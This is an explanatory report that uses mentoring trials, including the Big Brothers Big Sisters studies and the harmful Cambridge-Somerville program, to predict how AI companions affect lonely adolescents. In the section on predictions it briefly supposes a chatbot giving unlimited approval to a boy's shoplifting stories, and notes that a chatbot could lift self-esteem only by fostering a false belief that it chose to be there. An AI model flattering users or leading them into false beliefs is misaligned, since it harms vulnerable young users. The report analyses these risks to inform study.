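# What Failed Youth Mentoring Programs Predict About AI Companions for Isolated Young People

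## Youth mentoring programs and AI companions: what is being compared

Youth mentoring pairs a young person with an older adult, other than a parent, who meets them regularly and gives them steady support. Charities and schools have run such programs for generations, and researchers have spent some eighty years comparing young people who got a mentor with similar ones who did not. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship. Research on AI companions is only a few years old, and little of it concerns adolescents. The question is whether trials of human mentors can help predict how an unsupervised AI companion will affect a lonely adolescent.

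The mentoring evidence is useful for this comparison partly because it includes failures, which can help show how a supportive relationship goes wrong. Supervised mentoring can work, but at least one carefully run program left its participants worse off than they would have been without it.

In this report, "young people" are aged about 10 to 24, and "adolescents" about 10 to 17. An isolated young person has few people to talk to or rely on. A lonely one feels that their relationships fall short, which can happen even to someone with many friends.

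### An ordinary match and an ordinary chatbot

In a typical program, a parent, teacher or social worker refers a child who could use another adult in their life, and program staff interview the child and the family. Staff also screen volunteers by checking criminal records, calling references and asking why they want to spend time with a child. They then pair one mentor with one mentee, usually based on interests and how near they live to each other. The pair is called a "match". The two meet a few times a month for a few hours. They might go to a ball game, eat a burger or fill in a school application, and much of the time they do nothing that looks like counseling. Meanwhile, a staff member provides "match support" by keeping in touch with the mentor, the mentee and the parent, and stepping in if the mentor has stopped turning up or the parent dislikes what they are hearing. Eventually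 the match "closes", ideally with some warning and a proper goodbye.

An AI companion involves no referral or staff. The adolescent opens an app, enters a date of birth and picks or writes a character. Autonomy's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) defines AI companions as digital personas that simulate social relationships, often with humanlike avatars, customizable personalities and long-term memory. Memory matters because it lets the chatbot ask on Tuesday about the test the user was dreading on Monday. Gill's *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection* names three properties of these products: they adapt to the user's mood and preferences, they initiate and sustain interaction, and they present themselves as caring. They are also available at any hour. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) notes that parents often do not know the relationship exists.

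An AI companion is better defined by how people use it than by how it was designed. Gill's distinction between purpose-built companions, such as Character.AI and Replika, and general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, makes sense for designs, but young people also use general chatbots as companions. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17, and 40% named ChatGPT as the AI they used most. One child wrote, "ChatGPT is my friend." The narrower term "AI mentor" is also defined by use, and covers any AI system that gives a young person continuing advice and emotional support, however the company markets it.

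### How many young people use AI companions

The newest international survey, by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, covered 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. When Young Life, a Christian youth organization, asked adolescents and young adults in 11 countries, more than a third said they had an AI companion, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). The Gallup figure needs some care because it combines adolescents with people in their early twenties and because, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), the pollsters used non-random online samples in 14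 of the 16 countries.

A much higher figure circulates in the American debate. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,060 US adolescents aged 13 to 17 for the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. The gap between 72% and 33% is probably due mostly to how companion use was defined. Robb and Mann described companions to respondents as digital friends or characters who are always there for a personal conversation. Their examples included chatting about one's day, talking through feelings and role-playing with a character from a favorite show, and they told respondents that ChatGPT could count if used this way. Gallup counted companionship as one use of AI among several, and advice as a separate one. A 16-year-old who once asked ChatGPT how to patch things up with a friend would probably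 count as a companion user in Robb and Mann's survey but as an advice-seeker in Gallup's.

The share is lower than 72% when the question is about regular use or particular purposes. In Robb and Mann's sample, 52% used companions at least a few times a month, about as often as a mentor and mentee meet, and only 13% used them daily. A third (33%) used them for at least one social purpose, such as practicing conversation or role-playing. Only 12% used them for emotional or mental health support, and 9% treated the AI as a friend or best friend. The comparison with mentoring makes most sense for these last two groups. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports figures of the same order of magnitude from a separate Pew Research Center survey of US adolescents aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025. In that survey, 16% had used chatbots for casual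 conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

More recent American figures are higher, though the wording changed again. In March 2026, 37% of the AI users in Common Sense Media's sample had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, or about 32% of all the children surveyed. The share rose with age, from 29% of users aged 9 to 12 to 48% of those aged 16 and 17. It is hard to tell how much of the gap from Pew's 12% comes from growth over six months and how much from the difference between "discussing feelings" and "getting support". Among US adults aged 18 to 29, one in five gets emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

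Only 5% of the children in Common Sense Media's survey would take a personal problem to a chatbot before anyone else, but the figure was 14% among those who often feel lonely and 3% among those who hardly ever do. Gallup also found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend. Neither survey can show whether lonely people seek out chatbots, chatbots make people lonelier, or something else causes both.

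Gallup also found that respondents with no friendship of any kind covered by the survey were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. The association remained substantial after the researchers accounted for country, gender, age, urban or rural residence and the quality of the relationship with a parent or caregiver. A mentor is such an adult, but providing one would not necessarily lead to friendships, since whatever keeps a young person from making friends may also keep them from getting close to adults.

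### What a trial can show

Researchers run randomized trials to learn whether mentoring causes a change or only coincides with it. Suppose 1,200 lonely 14-year-olds apply to a program with 600 mentors. If staff choose who gets a mentor, they may favor the neediest children, or those whose parents return phone calls, and any later difference between the mentored children and the rest could come from how they were chosen. In a randomized trial, a lottery decides. The 600 children who get mentors and the 600 who don't should then be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so researchers can attribute later differences to the mentoring.

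Now suppose that 200 of the 600 winners never meet a mentor, because a volunteer drops out or a family moves. An intent-to-treat analysis still counts them in the mentored group. Leaving them out would make the lottery's two groups less comparable, because families that see a program through differ from families that don't. But including them dilutes the measured effect. If meeting a mentor lowers loneliness by 3 points and never meeting one changes nothing, the average reduction for the whole group is 3 × 400/600 = 2 points.

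The importance of a 2-point difference depends on the scale, so researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. With an SD of 10, the effect size is 2/10 = 0.2, which researchers commonly call small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average adolescent in the mentored group would be less lonely than about 58% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

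An average can also hide opposite results. If the isolated half of the mentored group became 6 points less lonely and the half with plenty of friends became 2 points lonelier, the average improvement would still be (6 − 2)/2 = 2 points. The number of friends would then be a moderator, a characteristic that changes the size of a program's effect or whether the program helps or harms. The half with plenty of friends would have suffered an iatrogenic effect, meaning harm from an intervention meant to help. A starker example would be a crime-prevention program whose participants commit more crimes than the comparison group.

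All of this applies equally to chatbots, which are also harder to withhold from a comparison group. A mentoring program can control who gets its mentors, but a researcher who gives an AI companion to half of a group of American adolescents cannot assume that the other half goes without one, because about half of that age group already used one regularly in 2025. If the comparison group downloads its own companions, the trial will tend to understate the chatbot's effects, good or bad.

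### Where the two relationships are alike and where they differ

| Feature | Mentor in a program | AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| **Alike** | | |
| Disclosure | Hears things that parents and friends may not | The same |
| Advice | Gives it, from an older person's experience | Gives it, on almost any subject |
| Attachment | The mentee may grow close to the mentor | The user may grow close to the character |
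| Power to end it | Mentee, mentor, parent or program | User or company |
| **Different** | | |
| Cost | Staff time and scarce volunteers | Little or nothing per conversation |
| Availability | A few hours, a few times a month | Any hour of any day |
| Shared activity | Outings, errands, games | Conversation and role-play on a screen |
| Own needs | Has moods, limits and other commitments | Has no outside life to make room for |
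| Links to other people | Can introduce the mentee to others | Can suggest people or services |
| Oversight | Staff talk to all sides | Usually no human supervisor |

AI companions and youth mentors are similar enough to compare seriously. Robb and Mann surveyed 13- to 17-year-olds, and 33% of those who used AI companions had at some point discussed an important matter with the AI instead of a person. In the whole sample, 23% trusted AI companions' advice "quite a bit" or "completely", and the 13- and 14-year-olds trusted it more than the older ones did. Common Sense Media's survey suggests some attachment as well, since a quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI said it sometimes understood them better than most people do.

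The strongest argument for AI companions is that they are available without a waiting list, while human support is scarce. Gill cites an average of 376 US students per school counselor, against a recommended 250, and reports that about a third of boys and young men have no adult male to turn to for help with schoolwork or relationships.

A chatbot's lack of needs has both a benefit and a possible drawback. In Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026), teenagers and young adults said they turned to chatbots to avoid burdening friends and family who had troubles of their own. "You don't want to trauma dump all over your friends, obviously," one explained. That is considerate, and for someone whose friends have asked for a break, a chatbot may be the best option that evening. But Gill worries that a relationship without mutual needs gives a boy no practice in meeting anyone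 else's. A mentor who is tired, late or bored by a video game gives him some of that practice.

Chatbots sometimes help connect young people with others, but not reliably. Among the children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had pointed them to mental health support, as did 48% of those who felt lonely at least sometimes. Giving a young person a phone number is also much less help than having an adult go with them to a youth club.

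Oversight is arguably the largest difference. Yu and colleagues showed parents and developmental psychology experts excerpts from Character.AI conversations donated by users aged 13 to 21. Parents tended to react to single alarming events, such as a mention of suicide, while the experts looked for patterns over time, such as repeated references to self-harm or deepening dependence. Mentoring program staff can notice such patterns through regular calls. AI companion users generally have nobody checking on them in this way, and adolescents do not reliably tell adults about problems themselves. Of the children aged 9 to 17 who said a chatbot had shown or told them something that wasn't OK for their age, only 33% had told a trusted adult.

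### From a mentoring result to a prediction

Mentoring programs and chatbots differ in too many ways for a mentoring trial to show directly what effect a chatbot would have. A mentoring result can predict a chatbot's effect only if the mechanism that produced the result could also operate in a chatbot, and the prediction must then be tested against data on AI.

Mentoring results are a better guide to the effects of AI companions when a chatbot can do what the mentor did to cause them. Suppose a mentor gets a shy 13-year-old into a swimming club, where she makes two friends. A chatbot can recommend the club, but it can't drive her there or talk to the coach, so her good result gives little reason to expect the same from an AI companion. Now suppose a mentor laughs along when a boy describes shoplifting, and this approval leads him to tell more such stories and perhaps to shoplift more so that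 he has more to tell. A chatbot can give unlimited approval, so this case predicts that an AI companion could have the same effect. Researchers can test that prediction by looking at how chatbots respond to such stories and what their users do next.

Mentoring research provides no evidence about effects of AI companions that work through mechanisms mentoring lacks, and that gap is no reason to assume the effects are harmless. For example, no ordinary program has tested a mentor who answers within seconds at any hour of the night, so we cannot tell from mentoring trials whether that would help or harm young people.

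The check against AI data is also limited because most chatbot experiments so far have recruited adults or university students. A finding about 25-year-olds may hold for a 14-year-old, but the 14-year-old has had less practice at friendship and usually lives with a parent, and either difference could change the result.

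## How supervised mentoring helps

Whether a chatbot could do what a mentor does depends on how mentors help. The psychologist Jean Rhodes has the most developed account, which *A Model for the Influence of Mentoring Relationships on Youth Development* (Rhodes, Spencer and colleagues, 2006) lays out step by step. Large trials give good reason to think that supervised mentoring helps adolescents, but much less reason to be confident in Rhodes's account of why.

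### Rhodes's model

The model starts with trust, which can take a long time to form. Mentors often describe an early period, sometimes as long as a year, when the mentee says little, misses appointments and doesn't return phone calls. If the mentor keeps turning up, the mentee may come to believe that the relationship will last. Rhodes and colleagues expect little benefit without a close, trusting relationship. Once it exists, they expect three kinds of development, each contributing to the others.

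Mentoring helps children develop socially and emotionally partly through ordinary fun, which is a relief for a child with a hard home life. A reliable mentor may also change what the child expects of other people. This part of the model is based on attachment theory, the theory that children learn from their caregivers whether others will comfort them when they need it. A girl whose father kept promising to visit but didn't come may have concluded that asking adults for anything is pointless. If her mentor turns up every other Saturday for a year, she has a reason to reconsider, and she may start asking a teacher or an aunt for help too. Mentors can also coach her through strong feelings by naming them, taking them seriously and then working out with her what to do about them.

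Cognitive development comes from conversation and from tasks that the mentee can manage with help but not yet alone, such as a first research project. Identity development comes from seeing a new example of what adult life can be. A boy who has never met an engineer may not think of engineering as something he could do. Rhodes and colleagues add that young people form opinions of themselves partly from how they think people who matter to them see them, so a mentor's good opinion can become part of the mentee's self-image. A mentor may also provide opportunities, for instance by getting the mentee a summer job.

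Some of the benefit should be indirect. A mentee who has learned to talk calmly with his mentor may fight less with his mother, and getting on better with her may improve his schoolwork or make him less likely to drink. The same skill could also help him make and keep friends.

The evidence for these steps was thin in 2006, as Rhodes and colleagues acknowledged. Researchers had found that mentees who felt close to their mentors tended to do better, and one study suggested that closeness mattered more than the amount of contact or the type of activity. But happier, more trusting children may find it easier to get close to a mentor, which could explain the link. Hardly anyone had studied whether mentors change a young person's identity.

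In *The Protective Influence of Mentoring on Adolescents' Substance Use*, Rhodes, Reddy and Grossman tested the indirect route more directly. They used data on 928 adolescents aged 10 to 16 who had applied to Big Brothers Big Sisters, the largest mentoring organization in the United States. They asked whether having a mentor improved relationships with parents and friends and raised self-worth, and whether those improvements then reduced drinking and drug use. This model did poorly in the full sample. Adolescents with mentors got on slightly better with their parents, but the difference could have been due to chance, and there was no clear effect on friendships, self-worth or drinking.

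The model did better among the 189 adolescents whose matches had lasted at least a year, who drank less and got on better with their parents than those without mentors. However, whose match lasted was not random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even in this group, the indirect routes together accounted for only about a seventh of the estimated reduction in drinking, and that part was not clearly different from zero. Rhodes, Reddy and Grossman nonetheless concluded that mentoring worked partly through relationships with parents, because the model fit the data much worse without that route. But the better fit largely reflects the fact that adolescents who get on well with their parents drink less, which would be true without mentors.

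### The trial of 1991–93

The data for that test came from the first large randomized trial of one-to-one mentoring, which recruited 1,138 young people aged 10 to 16 at eight Big Brothers Big Sisters agencies. A lottery decided who could get a mentor right away and who had to wait 18 months, and 78% of the lottery winners had a mentor by the end. Most agencies asked mentors for weekly outings.

After 18 months, 6% of the treatment group had started using illegal drugs, compared with 12% of the control group, according to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Big Brothers Big Sisters Community-Based Mentoring* (2026). The treatment group also reported hitting someone an average of 1.8 times in the past year, compared with 2.7 times for the control group. But the program had no significant effect on stealing, smoking, damaging property or time spent on homework.

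The researchers measured 48 outcomes and found a statistically significant benefit in eight, meaning a difference so large that chance alone would produce it less than one time in 20. Among 48 outcomes, chance should produce two or three significant differences, some of them unfavorable, so the eight benefits are hard to dismiss as a group, though any one of them could be a fluke. A more serious problem is that all the 18-month results came from what the young people told interviewers, who knew which group each of them was in.

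### College and earnings

US tax records, which don't rely on participants' own reports, became available two decades later. *The Long-Term Impacts of Mentors* (Bell and Petkova, 2023) linked participants to these records and found that the treatment group was 10 percentage points more likely to have attended college (61% against 51% in Arnold Ventures' summary). That would be a large effect for about 220 hours with a volunteer who was not there to tutor. However, *Randomized Controlled Trial of the Effects of the Big Brothers Big Sisters* (DuBois, Herrera and colleagues, 2025) reports that the difference was no longer significant in a later version of the analysis, once Bell and Petkova included their full set of control variables.

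Bell and Petkova found no clear effect on earnings in the randomized sample. Their estimate was imprecise, compatible with both no gain and a gain as large as 18%, so they turned to a larger set of records from the Boston agency. In those records, applicants who got a mentor earned 19% more between the ages of 20 and 25 than applicants who never got one.

Those two Boston groups were not assigned by lottery, so something other than mentoring may explain the gap. In DuBois and colleagues' later trial, the most common reason a child never got a mentor was that the agency had lost contact with the family, and a family that is hard to reach may have other troubles that affect a child's future earnings. Bell and Petkova reply that the Boston comparison gives roughly the same college effect as the lottery did. This makes the earnings result more believable, but a hidden difference between the groups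 could affect college and earnings differently. Big Brothers Big Sisters' *First-of-its-kind study reveals mentorship as a cost-effective solution to drive socioeconomic mobility* (2025) advertises a 15% boost in earnings, which the randomized evidence cannot confirm.

### The newer trial

The best current evidence comes from a trial by DuBois and colleagues. Between 2018 and 2020 they enrolled young people aged 10 and over, with an average age of 12, at 17 agencies in 13 states. Three out of four were randomly chosen to get a mentor, and the rest had to wait four years. The final analysis covers 1,353 participants, who were then about 16 on average.

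Only 68% of the treatment group got a mentor. Their first matches lasted 22.5 months on average, and they rated their closeness to the mentor at about 7.5 out of 10. DuBois and colleagues used an intent-to-treat analysis, so the treatment figures below include the 32% who never got a mentor.

| Outcome at four years | Treatment group | Control group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
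| Violence-related delinquency, past 2.5 years | 29.6% | 43.0% | Yes |
| Recurring substance use, past 6 months | 18.2% | 31.4% | Yes |
| Property-related delinquency, past 2.5 years | 26.4% | 34.1% | Not after correction for multiple tests |
| Arrest, past 4 years | 9.4% | 13.4% | No |
| Suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) | 16.6% | 28.4% | Yes |
| Suicide attempt | 6.6% | 9.4% | No |
| Leaving high school before graduating | 3.1% | 6.9% | Yes |

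These are substantial differences for a volunteer program. DuBois and colleagues calculated that about eight young people had to win a place in the lottery for one of them to avoid violent behavior. If the program did nothing for those who never got a mentor, the reduction in violence among those who did would be about 13.4/0.68, or 20 percentage points. But that estimate is wrong if winning a place and then never getting a mentor is itself harmful, as it may be.

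Suicidal ideation was one of many secondary outcomes, which calls for caution, but the difference would remain significant even after a strict correction for the roughly 50 outcomes in the trial. The treatment group also had fewer depressive symptoms (an effect size of 0.24) and higher life satisfaction (0.28). The trial had found no significant effect on any mental health measure at 18 months, so the benefit either took years to build up or became visible only as the participants reached an age when such problems are more common.

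The first reason for caution is missing data. At four years, the researchers obtained a survey from the young person or a parent in 84.5% of control cases but only 75% of treatment cases. They filled the gaps with statistical estimates that drew on earlier answers. The losses they could check probably didn't inflate the results, because the controls who didn't respond tended to be more troubled. Among these controls, 56.6% had a report of violent behavior at the start, compared with 33.6% of those who responded. The treatment group showed almost no such gap. The main results also changed very little when the researchers left out everyone with missing surveys. But the people lost from the two groups could still have differed in ways that nobody measured.

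Second, the clearest benefits rest on self-reports or parents' reports, with no hard confirmation from outside the family. A grateful family may describe a child's behavior generously. Arrest records don't have this weakness, and they showed no significant effect. At 18 months, families in the treatment group also reported significantly fewer arrests, but official records, which arrived later, showed a difference that could have been due to chance. The families may still be right, since the arrest rate was lower in the treatment group both times, arrests are rare, and records were missing for about a quarter of the sample.

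Third, DuBois chairs the research advisory committee of Big Brothers Big Sisters of America, Herrera sits on it, and both have been paid consultants to the organization. They disclose this and state that the organization had no control over their conclusions. They also registered their plan before the trial began, which limits their ability to select favorable results. They later split one planned measure of delinquency into two, but the original measure also showed a clear benefit (46.5% against 62.2%). Arnold Ventures paid for the trial and calls the overall evidence highly promising but not definitive. In 2026 DuBois, Herrera and Rivera published the four-year results in the *Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences* and described the effects on property-related delinquency and arrest as nonsignificant.

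The outcomes that did not change may matter most for isolated adolescents. The groups were nowhere near significantly different on 19 of the secondary outcomes, including support from friends, support from family, volunteering, and taking part in clubs, sports and other organized activities. The treatment group reported better social skills and fewer friends who got into trouble, and they were more likely to say they had a special person in their life, who may have been the mentor. So the average participant seems to have ended up happier and more socially skilled, but without a detectable gain in support from friends. The researchers did not include loneliness among their outcomes.

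### Average effects and disappointing trials

Big Brothers Big Sisters is a single, unusually well-established program. *The effectiveness of Chance UK's mentoring programme* reports that in meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, mentoring's average effect on behavior and emotions is about 0.2. The best-known meta-analyses are one of 73 studies by DuBois and colleagues in 2011 and one of 70 studies by Raposa and colleagues in 2019.

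The true average could well be lower. Many of the pooled studies did not assign participants by lottery, many were small, single-site studies, and some of the programs combined mentoring with tutoring or other services. Blueprints' *Big Brothers Big Sisters of America* covers 12 studies, but only the 1991–93 trial meets the registry's standards of evidence.

Mentoring in schools has done worse. Mentors there usually meet the child for shorter periods, during lunch or after class. In the Big Brothers Big Sisters school-based trial, most of whose participants were in grades 4 to 6, mentored children did better academically by the end of the school year and thought better of their academic abilities. The academic gains did not last into the next school year. *Developing a typology of mentoring programmes for young people attending secondary school* reports no strong evidence that the children's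 relationships or problem behavior improved. The US Department of Education evaluated its own school mentoring grants in 2009. Its researchers randomly assigned about 2,600 students in grades 4 to 8 and found no significant average effect on schoolwork, relationships or delinquency.

Community programs have also had mixed results. A trial followed 654 young people at two Big Brothers Big Sisters agencies for 13 months. The mentored group reported fewer depressive symptoms, but their answers showed no effect on the other academic, social and behavioral outcomes. Their parents reported fewer emotional, behavioral and peer problems. A trial of LET'S CONNECT, a program for young people who had trouble with their peers, found no effect on suicidal thoughts or behavior. Its participants had difficulties close to those of the isolated adolescents who might turn to a chatbot, so it is a useful check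 on the much better result from the newer Big Brothers Big Sisters trial.

The evidence suggests that community mentoring has a small average benefit, that a good program sustained for years can do considerably better, and that an hour a week at school often does little. Time together may not fully explain the difference. In the 1990s, six of the eight agencies asked for weekly meetings, while none in the newer trial required more than two a month, yet the newer results are at least as good.

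### Match support and other program practices

Match support starts with an introduction, often at the child's home, after the parent has approved the volunteer. Staff then phone the mentor, mentee and parent separately, about once a month each in the first year, according to Arnold Ventures. However, *Youth with chronic health problems* describes agencies that cut back to every two months after six months and every three months after a year. The staff member, who usually has some background in social services, asks how the match is going and advises on problems.

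A mentor may feel hurt because a 13-year-old barely speaks on outings, and might quit if no staff member calls. On a call, the staff member can explain that this is normal in the first months, or pass on news from the boy's mother that he talks about the outings all week. If the mother says instead that he comes home upset, the staff member can find out why before it happens again. Calling the mentor, the child and the mother separately helps because each may notice something the others miss or won't mention.

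This work plausibly accounts for much of the difference between good and bad programs, but no trial has shown it. The evidence comes mainly from comparing programs. DuBois and colleagues cite a 2002 meta-analysis, also led by DuBois, that linked larger effects to monitoring how well staff carried out the work, continuing to train mentors after the match had begun, structured activities and parent involvement. But a program that trains its mentors well probably also recruits better ones and has more money. Researchers would have to assign training at random to isolate its effect.

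Introducing structure too early can also cause problems. In interviews that Rhodes and colleagues describe, some mentors set out from the start to improve the young person's grades or behavior, and their matches were often short and frustrating. Others first learned what the mentee liked and turned to goals later, and they formed closer relationships. The newer trial is consistent with this pattern but did not test it. Most mentees said they and their mentors often did something fun, and 78% said the mentor was also helping them with specific goals.

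### What a chatbot could supply

A chatbot can most easily supply the cognitive part of Rhodes's model. It can explain fractions at the student's level, suggest the next step in a project or describe what an engineer does all day. Much emotion coaching also happens through words, so a well-designed chatbot could plausibly help a boy name his anger and plan what to say to his father. It can let him set the pace, as the more successful mentors did, and it won't quit because he stays quiet for three months.

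Persistence probably means less coming from a chatbot, though. A mentor gives up free time to keep showing up. DuBois described what this meant to mentees in UIC Today's *Big Brothers Big Sisters linked to lower violence and substance use*: "there was somebody in the world who wanted to spend time with me". If that belief is what raises a young person's self-esteem, a chatbot can produce the effect only by getting the user to believe something false. If being listened to is enough, a chatbot might do nearly as well. The mentoring trials can't show which is true, because every mentee had a mentor who both listened and had chosen to be there.

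None of these trials separated talking from going out together, either. The pandemic offers a rough hint, because it kept most matches in the newer trial from meeting in person for a time. DuBois and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason mental health had not improved at 18 months. If so, talking remotely is a weak substitute for meeting in person, even with a real mentor. But the pandemic also made many adolescents more anxious and depressed, which could have hidden a benefit, and the interim results did show less substance use and aggression despite the restrictions.

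Human mentors did not detectably increase mentees' support from friends or participation in clubs, even though they lived nearby and could have gone along to a first practice. DuBois and colleagues suspect that mentors would have to arrange such activities themselves, which the program does not emphasize. A chatbot is less able to arrange them, so it seems even less likely to expand an isolated adolescent's social circle.

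Mentoring's effects on parents would also be harder for an AI companion to reproduce. Parents in the newer trial reported being more involved with their children and somewhat more consistent in disciplining them. DuBois and colleagues think the outings may have given parents a rest, or better-behaved children may have been easier to raise. Program staff also speak with parents regularly. A chatbot could encourage a user to talk to his mother, but nobody would speak with her to get her view.

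A company would have to add match support, because a chatbot cannot be its own independent supervisor. DuBois and colleagues cite an estimate that adding a match costs $1,398 in the first month, mostly for recruiting, screening and pairing, and about $100 in each month after that. A chatbot would avoid much of the first month's cost and end the shortage of volunteers. It would save little in later months, because mentors are already unpaid and the money goes to the staff who make the support calls.

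## The Cambridge-Somerville trial and its evidence of harm

Professional staff and years of contact do not guarantee that mentoring helps. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which ran in two cities next to Boston from 1939 to 1945, had both. Yet when the criminologist Joan McCord traced its participants in middle age, the men who had been mentored were doing worse than those who had not. Her evidence of harm is weaker than its reputation suggests, but hard to dismiss.

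### Directed friendship

Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and Harvard professor, planned the study after reading that 80% of the men in a Massachusetts reformatory went back to crime within 5 to 15 years. He wanted to reach boys before they got into serious trouble, as Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022) recount in *Cohort Profile*. His method was "directed friendship", in which a counselor would build a boy's character by example and support his family without replacing it. Cabot also wanted proof that it worked, so he designed the study as one of the first randomized trials of any social program.

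A committee chose boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class neighborhoods. Many stole, skipped school or threw tantrums, but the committee included about as many boys whom teachers rated "average", so that taking part would not mark a boy as a delinquent. Psychologists rated each boy on 142 characteristics, including his health, his aggressiveness and his father's occupation, then used these ratings to sort 650 boys into 325 closely matched pairs. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counselor. The staff made exceptions for 48 boys. Eight entered after the program had begun, and 40 went into the same group as their brother.

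The counselors were paid professionals who visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. Mentors in today's Big Brothers Big Sisters program meet with their mentees about as often, but for a much shorter period. *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981) reports that more than half of the boys in the treatment group received tutoring, more than 100 received medical or psychiatric care, and almost half went to summer camp. Counselors also took boys swimming and to ball games, encouraged them to go to church, and advised their parents. The control group received no services from the program.

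In 1942 wartime shortages, including gasoline rationing, forced the staff to cut the study to 253 pairs. In deciding whom to drop, they considered how cooperative a boy had been, how much work his counselor had already done and how far away his family had moved. When they dropped a boy from treatment, they also dropped his partner from the control group. This kept the groups balanced on the original ratings, but the staff could judge cooperativeness only in boys who had counselors. If uncooperative boys were more likely to end up in trouble, removing them would have made the program look better than it was, so the cut is not an obvious explanation for the harm McCord found later.

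### The early follow-ups

Researchers have traced the participants four times.

| Follow-up | Measure | Treatment group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948, aged 14 to 22 | Had appeared in court | 96 of 325 | 92 of 325 |
| | Offenses charged | 264 | 216 |
| 1956, aged 22 to 30 | Had a conviction for a serious crime | 107 of 253 | 95 of 253 |
| | Total convictions | 315 | 344 |
| 1979, aged 45 to 53 | Serious conviction, early death or serious diagnosis | 42% | 32% |
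| 2018, survivors aged 84 to 92 | Had died | 231 of 248 traced | 215 of 240 traced |

None of the differences in 1948 or 1956 was statistically significant. In 1956 McCord and her husband, William McCord, also found no difference in alcoholism, which affected about 10% of the men. They concluded that the program had failed to prevent crime, and nobody then had reason to think it had done harm.

A trial of this size can easily miss a modest effect. In 1956 the share of men with a serious conviction was about 5 percentage points higher in the treatment group than in the control group. A rough calculation that ignores the pairing gives a 95% interval from 4 points lower to 13 points higher, so the data were compatible with a small benefit, no effect or considerable harm. Other early results favored the program. The treatment group had fewer convictions in total, and by 1948, 8 of its members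 had been in institutions for older offenders, compared with 15 in the control group.

### McCord's follow-up in middle age

McCord began looking for the men again in 1975, and by 1979 she had records for 494 of the 506. When one man's family told her research assistant that he had died in a car accident in Canada, McCord wanted documentary proof. After more than a year, the assistant found him alive in Cambridge and interviewed him. The assistant tells the story in Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*.

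The treatment group was significantly more likely than the control group to have died before age 35, to have symptoms of alcoholism, to show signs of mental illness and to have a stress-related disorder, especially high blood pressure or heart trouble. Its members held less prestigious jobs and more often found their work unsatisfying. Among men who had committed a crime, those from the treatment group were more likely to have committed another. McCord had expected the program's benefits to finally show up, and she was so surprised that she redid the analysis from scratch.

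In 1981 she combined the worst outcomes into one measure. A man had an "undesirable outcome" if he had been convicted of an index crime (one on the FBI's list of serious crimes), had died before 35, or had a medical diagnosis of alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. This was true of 42% of the treatment group and 32% of the control group, or about one extra bad outcome for every ten boys who got a counselor. A rough calculation like the earlier one gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 18 percentage points for the difference, so the harm could have been very large for a social program or very small.

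The finding on repeat crime is harder to interpret because it leaves out the men who never offended. If the program had kept some boys from ever committing a crime, and most of them would otherwise have offended only once, the remaining offenders in the treatment group would include a higher share of repeat offenders even though the program had only reduced crime. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, but the coin toss does not rule it out, because only the full groups were made comparable.

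### What the men said about the program

The men remembered their counselors warmly. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, McCord's son, who helped track them down, said a typical comment was "It was one of the best things that happened in my life." Some said that without the counselors they would have gone to prison.

Some of this warmth may reflect who agreed to talk. About 70% of the men McCord located gave an interview or filled in a questionnaire, and those with unpleasant memories of the program may have been less willing. But even if all of them had been grateful, their gratitude would not show that the program had worked. A man can remember that his counselor was kind and that they had a good time at the ball game, but when he says that he would have gone to prison without the counselor, he is guessing. The best available evidence of how the men would have fared without the program is the control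 group, whose members avoided serious trouble more often.

The men may have been right about the friendship itself. A boy can have a good friend for five years and still be worse off at 45. Some of the proposed explanations for the harm even depend on the friendship having been good, since losing a counselor would hardly have hurt a boy who didn't care about him.

### Whether more treatment went with more harm

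Sayre-McCord also told Freakonomics Radio that boys who spent longer in the program were more likely to be harmed. If the program caused the harm, we would expect this pattern, and it would cast doubt on the assumption that longer mentoring relationships are better.

But chance did not decide how much treatment a boy got. A counselor who learned that a 12-year-old had started stealing would probably have visited him more often and kept his case open longer. Longer treatment would then be associated with worse outcomes even if the treatment had no effect. Comparing each boy with his partner in the control group only partly solves this problem, because the pairs were similar when the psychologists rated them, but one boy could have run into trouble two years later while the other did not. The pattern is consistent with harm, but it adds little to the evidence from the coin toss.

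### Possible explanations

In 1981, McCord attributed the harm to the program raising the boys' hopes without giving them the means to fulfill them. For example, a counselor might tutor a boy from a poor family, take him to places his parents have never been and tell him he could go far. At 18 the boy has no money for college, and the counselor is gone. He takes a factory job that would have satisfied the boy he was matched with in the control group, and he feels like a failure. Over the years, the disappointment might lead him to drink or make him ill.

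Welsh and colleagues think McCord found some support for this account. The treatment group's dissatisfaction with work fits it, but these men also had less prestigious jobs, which could have made them dissatisfied whatever they had hoped for. The timing fits well, because many people don't find out how their careers will go until long after adolescence.

Sayre-McCord says his mother, Joan McCord, favored a related explanation, that the counselors passed on values better suited to their own lives than to the boys'. The counselors were fairly privileged. A boy who learned from one of them to trust officials and speak his mind to his boss might have found that this worked less well for a laborer in Somerville. The harm would then come from acting on unsuitable advice, whether or not the boy felt disappointed. McCord died in 2004, before she could test this explanation.

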